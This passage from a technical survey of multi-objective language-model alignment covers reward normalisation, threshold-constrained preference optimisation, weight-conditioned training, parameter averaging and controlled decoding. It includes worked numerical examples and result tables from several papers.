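GDPO divides scores by their spread within each prompt's group, while MO-MPO would divide them by one temperature for the whole batch. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt score between 5.00 and 5.01 on harmlessness. Under MO-MPO, that prompt would hardly affect the harmlessness weights. GDPO would give these differences as much weight as if the scores ranged from 0 to 10, even if the differences were only noise in the reward model.

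Karouzos and Aletras tested the effect of this normalisation on their own method, LambdaMix, which trains one model for all weights. The first task was to give helpful and harmless answers to prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The second was to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset while following two instructions about format, length or wording. The third was to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer, such as their age or job. The table gives hypervolumes, which can be compared only within a row.

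| Task | Base model | Each reward standardised | Not standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.8481 |
| Mathematics with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 |
| Mathematics with instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 |
| Mathematics with instructions | Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 |
| Mathematics with instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 |
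| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4378 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.4552 |

On the first task, standardising the rewards gave a higher hypervolume on all four models that Karouzos and Aletras tried. The rewards for that task come from learned models and have arbitrary units, which normalisation is meant to correct for. The two mathematics rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so there was less to gain from standardising them. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising can upset the balance between such rewards by magnifying whichever one varies least within a group.

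### Thresholds instead of weights

Weights are hard to interpret even when the units match. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what a user would mean by "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe". Their method, MOPO, maximises a primary objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold $b_k$:

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k(\pi)\ge b_k\;\text{ for }k\ge 2$$

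Here $P_k(\pi)$ is the probability that a person judging by objective $k$ would prefer a response from $\pi$ to a response from the model that produced the training data. MOPO estimates these probabilities from pairwise comparisons, without reward models. Every objective is a probability, so differences in scale matter much less than with raw rewards.

The solution is another exponential tilt. Writing $P_k(y)$ for the same probability for a single response, and $\nu_k\ge0$ for the Lagrange multiplier of threshold $k$,

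$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P_1(y)+\sum_{k\ge2}\nu_k P_k(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

So using a threshold is equivalent to using a weighted sum whose weights the algorithm finds automatically. An objective's weight, called its multiplier, rises when the policy falls short of the threshold and is zero if the policy would meet the threshold without the constraint.

The three replies, with rewards of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), show how this works with rewards in place of probabilities. At $\eta=1$, raising mean harmlessness from the helpfulness-only policy's 1.62 to a threshold of 2.5 requires a multiplier of about 0.74. The frank, careful and refusing replies then have probabilities of 0.325, 0.526 and 0.149, and mean helpfulness is 3.03. Multiplying the helpfulness rewards by 20 raises the multiplier to about 10.5 and changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.75 and almost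 zero. The policy changes because the larger rewards make the KL penalty relatively weaker, but mean harmlessness stays at 2.5. A fixed, equally weighted sum of the rescaled helpfulness rewards and the harmlessness rewards would give the frank reply a probability of 0.9999.

However, a threshold on an average does not rule out extreme replies. If the careful answer scores only 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and drift is not penalised, the best way to reach a mean harmlessness of 2 is to give the frank answer two thirds of the time, refuse the rest of the time, and never give the careful answer. Mean helpfulness is then 3.

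The same mathematics can control the mix of responses a model gives, which is known as distributional control. Suppose that one fifth of the doctors in a model's stories are women and a developer wants half. The distribution that meets this requirement with the smallest drift is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\nu\,\phi(y))$, renormalised, where $\phi(y)$ is 1 if the doctor in the story is a woman and 0 otherwise, and $\nu$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the developer instead requires the doctor to be a woman in every story, $\nu$ grows without limit, and the target is the base model conditioned on the doctor being a woman.

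Like MO-MPO, MOPO fits the policy to its target by maximising a weighted likelihood, here over responses already in the dataset, each weighted by $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy. The estimated probabilities contain errors, so a policy that appears to meet a threshold might miss it in use. MOPO therefore applies each threshold to a pessimistic estimate. It obtains this estimate by using MO-MPO's tilt with the sign reversed, so that weight shifts towards the responses that do worst on that objective, within a KL budget.

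In practice Agnihotri and colleagues don't know which thresholds are attainable, so they periodically reset each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. This avoids searching for thresholds, but it makes the method less appealing because the developer now chooses the fraction instead of a meaningful level of harmlessness.

The main tests of MOPO used models of up to 8 billion parameters, the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. On Zephyr-7B, MOPO reached normalised rewards of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which uses supervised training to make a model's responses match reward values given in the prompt, reached 0.43 and 0.46. Multi-objective DPO, trained on a weighted combination of rewards, reached 0.35 and 0.33. On Mistral-7B, however, PARM, which steers a model with a separate reward model,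 matched MOPO on harmlessness and was slightly more helpful.

On Zephyr-7B, training for helpfulness alone gave scores of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. Training for all three objectives with MOPO gave 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. Agnihotri and colleagues also used thresholds to keep response length between two limits. The mean length was within the limits each time, although individual responses could still fall outside them.

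### One training run for each preference, or one for each reward

The standard way to fine-tune a model with weighted objectives is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), which combines the rewards into a weighted sum (linear scalarisation) and trains the model with PPO. Each new set of weights requires another training run. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed eleven runs, totalling 102 GPU hours, to trace a Pareto front for two objectives with LLaMA-2-7B.

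Rewarded soups reduces this to one run per reward. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, giving parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$. For any weights $w$, they then used a single model with parameters

$$\theta(w)=\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

A simple case shows why averaging the parameters of two neural networks might give a working model. Suppose a model has just three parameters, the log-probabilities of the three replies up to a constant. Training it on reward $k$ moves the parameters from $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+R_k/\eta$. The average of the helpfulness and harmlessness models is therefore $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\tfrac12(R_1+R_2)/\eta$, which is exactly what MORLHF would find for equal weights. This average favours the compromise reply, the careful answer, giving it a probability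 of 0.452 at $\eta=1$. DiME averages the probabilities themselves, which favours the extreme replies and would give the careful answer only 0.259.

Real networks are not linear in their parameters, so the argument holds only while fine-tuning keeps the copies close together. Rame and colleagues assume that the averaged model's reward is at least the average of the separate models' rewards. They prove that this roughly holds when each reward is quadratic in the parameters and the rewards curve along the same axes.

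In experiments with LLaMA-7B, rewarded soups traced fronts close to those of MORLHF with only two training runs. A front's score is the area between it and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Rewarded soups scored 0.367 on news summaries, compared with 0.340 for MORLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.186. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each copy of the model on a mixture of rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and corrects for the mixture when averaging the copies.

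### Weights that change during training

An optimiser can also recompute the weights at every step, so that no objective falls behind. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the gradient of each objective's loss, $\nabla L_k$, and looks for the weighted average with the smallest length:

$$\min_{c}\;\Bigl\|\sum_k c_k\nabla L_k\Bigr\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_k\ge0,\;\sum_k c_k=1$$

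A small step against this vector lowers every loss. If the vector is zero, no direction improves every objective. However, short gradients receive large weights. An objective that has almost converged has a short gradient, so it can receive nearly all the weight and halt training.

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, which favours objectives whose loss is still high. It then applies the weights to the original gradients. The combined step is therefore no longer guaranteed to improve every objective, because that guarantee covers only the vector that the algorithm minimised, which combines the divided gradients.

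The experiments used one DPO loss for each of four objectives (instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness) on the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4o judged the results against the best responses in the dataset. With Gemma-2-2b-it, the method raised the net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) by 2.3 points from the starting model's 13.8. It was the only method tested with a statistically significant overall gain over the starting model, but its lead over fixed equal weights was less than one point on every objective. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a version that scales all gradients to the same length did better on three of the four objectives. MGDA also produces only one compromise, so it doesn't help a user who wants a different one.

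### One model for every preference

A model can serve many preferences if it takes the weights as an input. Developers draw a new set of weights $w$ for each training prompt, show it to the model and reward the response by the same weights:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Bigl[\sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)\Bigr]$$

Conditional Language Policy (2024) put the objectives' weights in the prompt or used them to combine sets of learned parameters. Multi-objective online DPO (2025) also put them in the prompt, but trained on pairs of responses that the model sampled during training. Panacea (2024) built them into the network's adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen parameters of the base model. Each method needs one training run, and the objectives' weights can change with every request.

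Maximising the weighted sum doesn't ensure that the output follows the weights. If one reward is easier to raise than the other, the model may produce much the same response whatever weights are requested. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the model's average rewards and the requested weights, once that distance exceeds a tolerance. At each step, a two-term version of MGDA sets how much the penalty counts relative to the weighted reward.

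The penalty makes sense only if rewards and weights are on the same scale, because a weight of 0.7 sets a target reward of 0.7. If the helpfulness reward is 0.9, the penalty pushes it down towards that target. He and colleagues accept this, arguing that a controllable model should match the user's request even if that means a lower reward.

They trained Llama-2 on prompts from HH-RLHF. The hypervolumes were as follows.

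| Objectives | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |

MORLHF was at a disadvantage because it had only five sets of weights, while the other methods had eleven. The size of the gap on humour is still odd, because MORLHF maximises the weighted reward directly for any given weights, so with enough training a shared model should at best equal it. MOC's lead therefore probably reflects how well each method trained under these conditions. MOC and MORLHF both had perfect scores on whether rewards rise in the order of the requested weights.

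LambdaMix uses the weights to change the parameters instead of the prompt. It gives each objective its own adapter and adds the adapters to the frozen weights $W_0$ of each layer:

$$W(w)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_k w_k B_kA_k$$

The matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ make up the adapter for objective $k$, $r$ limits its size, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The method resembles rewarded soups, except that it trains the adapters together. For each set of objective weights, the mixed model generates a group of responses, and the same weights determine which responses to reinforce. Training begins with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

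On PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's mean helpfulness varied by 1.93 points and its harmlessness by 1.98 across eleven settings, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model with the weights in its prompt. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, moving the weight from instructions to accuracy raised accuracy from 47% to 95% but lowered compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every conditioned or averaged model on these two tasks, for all four base models. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a hierarchical mixture of experts, which chooses between separately trained adapters, did better than LambdaMix on both tasks.

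Karouzos and Aletras also trained the same two adapters with the mixture fixed at one half, with the reward weights fixed at one half, and with both fixed. The results for Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF help separate overall quality from steerability.

| Training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
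| Only the reward weights vary | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Both fixed at one half | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 |

Varying the mixture and the reward weights together clearly makes LambdaMix steerable. The version with both fixed is barely steerable, yet it achieves almost half of LambdaMix's hypervolume lead over the prompt-conditioned model. Something else about the adapters or their training must explain that part of the lead.

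Separate training for each preference did worse here too. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for a model trained with GDPO for those weights alone. Both used 32,000 training responses, so LambdaMix did not benefit from a longer run. These scores are averages, and scores on single prompts can be erratic. When asked about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

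### Which preferences to train on

Any method that takes weights as input needs a rule for drawing them during training. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that add up to one. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make all pairs of weights equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced pairs, and (0.5, 0.5) favours pairs that put most of the weight on one objective.

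Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the objectives. On HH-RLHF, (5, 5) was the best of these three for harmlessness and helpfulness and the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Developers of earlier methods tuned the distribution for each task. Lee and colleagues let it change during training instead, in a method called MAESTRO:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Bigl[\sum_k w_kR_k(x,y)\Bigr]$$

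Each iteration first tests the model on eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The algorithm makes weights that lead to lower weighted scores more likely by multiplying each $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-s\,g_i)$, where $g_i$ estimates how much raising $\alpha_i$ would raise the average score and $s$ is a step size. It then draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and updates the model with PPO. Limits on $\alpha$ prevent the distribution from narrowing to a single preference.

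To compute the test scores, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch, so a reward with large values can't dominate the choice of weights. PPO still uses a weighted sum based on the raw rewards, so the problem of scale that motivated MO-MPO remains in the policy update. Estimating a separate advantage for each objective may reduce it.

The preference with the lowest score also doesn't always gain the most from more training. A model that always gave the best of the three replies would earn a weighted reward of 4 for either extreme preference but only 3 for equal weights. With MAESTRO's smoothed ranks, the scores in a batch containing each reply once would be 0.84, 0.57 and 0.84, so the algorithm would shift training towards equal weights, even though the model already gives the best reply there. A better target might be the gap between the current score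 and the best attainable one, but finding the latter would require a separate training run for each preference.

This does not seem to have hurt the results much in the experiments. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, including the pair for which balanced weights worked badly. With LLaMA-2-7B it had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs that Lee and colleagues list, although Bone Soups was about as good for humour and helpfulness on BeaverTails, another dialogue dataset. MAESTRO also needed the fewest resources to train, as these figures for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails show.

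| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 1, with extra stages or epochs | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1, with extra stages or epochs | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

One run of MORLHF or rewarded soups took about 9.3 hours, so MAESTRO saves time over them almost entirely by training once.

MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Its success is hard to reconcile with LambdaMix's results, where the weights barely affected prompt-conditioned models. The experiments used different base models, reward models and amounts of training, and neither paper tests the other's method. Lee and colleagues agree that instructions alone have little effect. When they prompted a model trained on one pair of objectives with a different pair, its rewards covered a range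 four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts.

Most of these comparisons score responses with the same reward models that guided training, which favours a method that has learned to exploit those reward models' errors. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had used. MAESTRO stayed ahead. RiC had done well under the original reward models, but its front collapsed under the new ones.

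## How does controlled decoding steer a frozen model?

Controlled decoding steers the base model while it generates a response, without changing its parameters. A reward model scores finished responses, but a decoder has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so it needs a prediction of the final reward from the unfinished response.

### Predicting an attribute in advance

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, made such predictions for attributes that a text either has or lacks, such as formality. Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a response, $z$ for a candidate next token and $a$ for the event that the finished text has the attribute. Bayes' rule gives

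$$P(z\mid x,y_{\le t},a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;P(a\mid x,y_{\le t},z)$$

The base model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier estimates the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and gave each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to estimate how likely the finished text is to be formal, rather than whether the prefix itself is formal.

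One test of FUDGE was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. One line had to rhyme with "fear", but after seven syllables it was too early for "clear". The steered model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Over 154 opening lines, FUDGE met all three conditions 44% of the time. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the same conditions met them 21% of the time, and the unmodified model never did. The stricter form reduced grammaticality, with FUDGE and the fine-tuned model both scoring 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the unmodified model.

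Another test measured whether FUDGE could make translations from Spanish more formal. It raised a fine-tuned translation model's formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while the BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, barely changed, from 22.0 to 22.2. Rewriting the translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6 because much of the meaning was lost.

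With a perfect classifier, FUDGE would sample exactly from the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute. This conditional distribution is the base model's distribution over whole responses, exponentially tilted with $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ as the reward and a temperature of 1. Controlled decoding applies the same idea to any numerical reward.

### The value of an unfinished response

Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the expected final reward if the base model completes the response:

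$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]$$

The expectation is over all the ways in which the base model might continue. For a finished response, the value is simply the reward.

Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine, and the base model has three candidates for the first token. "Please" has probability 0.6 and usually leads to advice to ask a pharmacist. "Adults" has probability 0.3 and usually leads to a specific dose. "It" has probability 0.1 and could lead to either. Their helpfulness values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The value of the prompt before the first token is the average of these values weighted by the base probabilities, $0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.41$.

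At each step, controlled decoding looks for a distribution over the next token that has a high expected value but stays close to the base model's distribution:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\sum_z \pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,y_{\le t},z)\;-\;\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\bigr)$$

Mudgal and colleagues subtract the value of the current prefix from the first term, which doesn't affect the solution. The problem has the same form as the penalised problem for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses and values in place of rewards. Its solution is again an exponential tilt:

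$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;e^{V(x,y_{\le t},z)/\eta}}{\sum_{z'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z'\mid x,y_{\le t})\;e^{V(x,y_{\le t},z')/\eta}}$$

The normalising constant is now a sum over the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, instead of over every possible response, so a decoder can calculate it at every step. In the example, with $\eta=0.25$ and helpfulness as the only reward, the probability of "Adults" rises from 0.3 to 0.78.

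### Where the tokenwise objective falls short

Mudgal and colleagues note that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The value $V$ is calculated as if the base model will write the rest of the response unaided, but the decoder will also steer every later token.

To find the correct value, start from the whole-response tilt and add up the probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix and next token. The probability of $z$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})$ times the average of $\exp(r/\eta)$ over the base model's completions. So the value that belongs in the exponent is

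$$V_\eta(x,y_{\le t})=\eta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\bigl[e^{r(x,y)/\eta}\bigr]$$

When $\eta$ is large, $V_\eta$ is approximately $V$ plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\eta$. The extra term raises the value of prefixes with uncertain outcomes, because later steering can make the good outcomes more likely.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. In the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The base model's expected rewards are therefore 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so as the temperature approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left, whereas the correct policy goes right and earns 1.

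The loss is smaller at moderate temperatures. For example, with $\eta=0.25$ and a base model that chooses each branch half the time, controlled decoding goes left with probability 0.55 and the correct policy with probability 0.29. Once in the right branch, both policies reach the reward of 1 with probability 0.74, far above the 0.05 used in the base-model value. The mean reward is 0.39 for controlled decoding and 0.56 for the correct policy. Controlled decoding also drifts less here, so it is fairer to compare the reward minus $\eta$ times the drift, which is 0.20 for controlled decoding and 0.24 for the correct policy.

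Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, uses $V_\eta$. They compared Q♯ with controlled decoding on two sets of mathematics problems, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Problems and base model | Accuracy: base (%) | Accuracy: controlled decoding (%) | Accuracy: Q♯ (%) | Drift: controlled decoding | Drift: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
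| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy are small, but controlled decoding drifted two to three times as far. The form of the value helps explain the larger drift. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so $V$ is the probability $p$ that the base model will get the answer right. At $\eta=0.1$, if two tokens have $p=0.9$ and $p=0.6$, controlled decoding multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by about 20, while the correct multiplier is 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while the correct multiplier is 9.6. Controlled decoding therefore pushes hardest where the base model would probably have succeeded anyway. The table doesn't isolate this effect, because Q♯ also uses a different training loss and collects new training data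 with the steered model.

### Training the prefix scorer

Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly, since it averages over every possible completion. Controlled decoding approximates $V$ with a prefix scorer, a neural network $V_\theta$. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train this network.

CD-FUDGE is a regression on the final reward. For each prompt, the base model writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response:

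$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\tfrac12\sum_{t}\bigl(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\bigr)^2\right]$$

A single score is a noisy target, because the same prefix could have led to a very different response. But minimising squared error trains the scorer to predict the mean reward of a prefix's completions, which is the prefix's value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the same as the gradient from training on the true values.

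The responses used to train CD-FUDGE's scorer must come from the base model. If people or another language model wrote them, the scorer would learn the expected reward when those writers finish the response. Training requires only samples of the base model's text and their rewards, not its parameters or token probabilities.

CD-Q relies on a consistency condition known as a Bellman equation. The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the medicine example, the scorer's target for the prompt would be the 0.41 calculated above. The loss is

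$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\sum_t\bigl(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-v_t\bigr)^2\right],\qquad v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)&\text{if the response is unfinished}\\ r(x,y)&\text{if it is finished}\end{cases}$$

The target $v_t$ contains the scorer's own predictions, but training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Information about the reward starts at the last token and spreads back to earlier ones over many updates. The responses can come from any source because the sum already accounts for the base model's next-token probabilities, but CD-Q needs those probabilities at every position during training. The convergence proof for CD-FUDGE doesn't cover CD-Q, although Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification has a guarantee.

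CD-FUDGE has noisy targets, while CD-Q's targets are smoother but wrong until the scorer is accurate. When Mudgal and colleagues used both methods to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. They suspect this noise is why CD-FUDGE did poorly at choosing between blocks of text when length was the reward.

Other results support a target closer to CD-FUDGE's. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They trained their scorer on a blend of the final reward and the scorer's own later predictions, with most of the weight on rewards far ahead. Results were slightly worse when they looked only one token ahead, as CD-Q does.

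### Choosing one token at a time

In tokenwise decoding, the base model reads the prompt and the response so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the scorer assigns a value to each token. The decoder divides the values by $\eta$, adds them to the logarithms of the base probabilities, renormalises and samples one token. It appends this token to the response and repeats until the response ends.

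The amount of computation depends on how the scorer produces its values. Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token, which requires a scorer that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once. Such a scorer is fast but hard to train. Han and colleagues point out that rare tokens hardly appear in the training data, so their values can be almost arbitrary. Their version of this scorer did much worse when they averaged over the whole vocabulary in the Bellman target, as CD-Q does, than when they used only the token that came next in the data.

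The alternative is a scorer that reads a prefix with one candidate token attached and outputs one number. Scoring every token in the vocabulary this way would be far too slow, so decoders score only the most likely candidates. Yang and Klein used the top 200 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that 20 worked about as well as the full vocabulary, and they evaluated all 20 in one pass by preventing the candidates from influencing one another. On their validation problems, the single-number scorer was about one percentage point more accurate than the whole-vocabulary scorer.

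Han and colleagues estimate that tokenwise decoding uses $m+kn$ compute per token, where $m$ is the compute needed to run the base model, $n$ the compute needed to run the scorer, and $k$ the number of candidates. Best-of-$K$ uses $K(m+n)$, where $n$ is now the compute needed to run the reward model. With 20 candidates and a scorer as large as the base model, tokenwise decoding uses $21m$. Best-of-128 uses at least $128m$, about six times as much, which agrees with the saving they report. A smaller scorer would save more compute.

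The temperature is also a run-time setting. Han and colleagues trained one scorer to favour short answers and found that responses became steadily shorter as they increased its influence. But a moderate temperature can leave much of the base model's behaviour in place. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a base model that answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. If the neutral answer gets a reward of 2, the slanted one gets 1 and $\eta=1$, the tilted model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time.

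### Choosing one block at a time

In blockwise decoding, the base model samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the scorer evaluates the prefix with each continuation attached. The decoder adds the continuation with the highest value to the prefix and repeats the process until a chosen continuation ends the response.

$K$ replaces the temperature as the control on how far the output moves from the base model, with a larger $K$ moving it further. Blockwise decoding always picks the sampled block with the highest value, however small its lead. Because only the order of the values matters, multiplying the reward by 20 when there is only one reward doesn't change which block is picked.

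Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that blockwise decoding becomes best-of-$K$ if a block is long enough to hold a whole response. For the same $K$, the two methods generate the same number of tokens, so a server can handle about as many requests with either. Blockwise decoding can show the user some text after $M$ tokens, whereas best-of-$K$ has to finish all $K$ responses first.

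Blockwise decoding can also work with a smaller $K$. Mudgal and colleagues found that, with length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q with $K=6$ gave about the same length and drift as best-of-50. The usual upper bound on the drift of best-of-$K$ is $\log K-(K-1)/K$ nats, and blockwise decoding can add that amount once per block. For a response of 96 tokens in blocks of 32, the drift bounds are as follows.

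| | Tokenwise | Blockwise, $K=6$ | Best-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated by the base model | 96 | 576 | 4,800 |
| Calls to the scorer or reward model | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| Tokens of delay before any text can appear | 1 | 32 | 96 |
| Upper bound on drift (nats) | depends on $\eta$ | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The tokenwise figures assume a whole-vocabulary scorer. Calls also differ in size, because a scorer processes a whole block at each blockwise call and a reward model processes a whole response.

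Blockwise decoding is more efficient than best-of-$K$ because it chooses repeatedly. Choosing among six blocks three times can produce many more combinations than the 18 blocks the model writes. But each choice relies on a prediction about unfinished text, whereas best-of-$K$ uses the reward of the finished response. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward, neither version of blockwise decoding matched best-of-$K$. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same drift. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens because longer ones would lose the efficiency gain over best-of-$K$.

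The decoder can keep several unfinished responses at each step instead of committing to one block. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) does this with a beam search that keeps the highest-valued responses and chooses between them at the end.

### Combining rewards at run time

Controlled decoding can balance several objectives because values add up. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so if $V_k$ is the value function for reward $r_k$, the value function for $\sum_k w_k r_k$ is $\sum_k w_k V_k$. A developer trains one scorer per reward, and the decoder combines them:

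$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac1\eta\sum_k w_k V_k(x,y_{\le t},z)\right)$$

This is linear scalarisation, but the weights are applied only at this step, so a user can change them with each request, or even partway through a response, without further training. Mudgal and colleagues used this to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while penalising length.

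For the question about the medicine, suppose the harmlessness values of "Please", "Adults" and "It" are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. The table below shows the combined policy at $\eta=0.25$. The last two columns give the expected rewards if the base model writes the rest of the response.

| Weight on helpfulness | "Please" | "Adults" | "It" | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
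| 0.1 | 0.856 | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.344 | 0.094 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.201 | 0.712 | 0.087 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In each row except the first, the remaining weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, the combined values are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55, so the policy hardly changes. Blockwise decoding would have a stronger effect. If the three tokens were whole blocks, the decoder would choose "Adults" whenever it appeared in the sample. For $K=4$, the probability of that is $1-0.7^4$, or about 0.76.

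Reward scale is also a problem in controlled decoding. With tokenwise decoding, multiplying the helpfulness values by 20 would make "Adults" almost certain under equal weights. Scale doesn't affect blockwise decoding when there is only one reward, but when there are several, a large reward can dominate the sum that determines the order.

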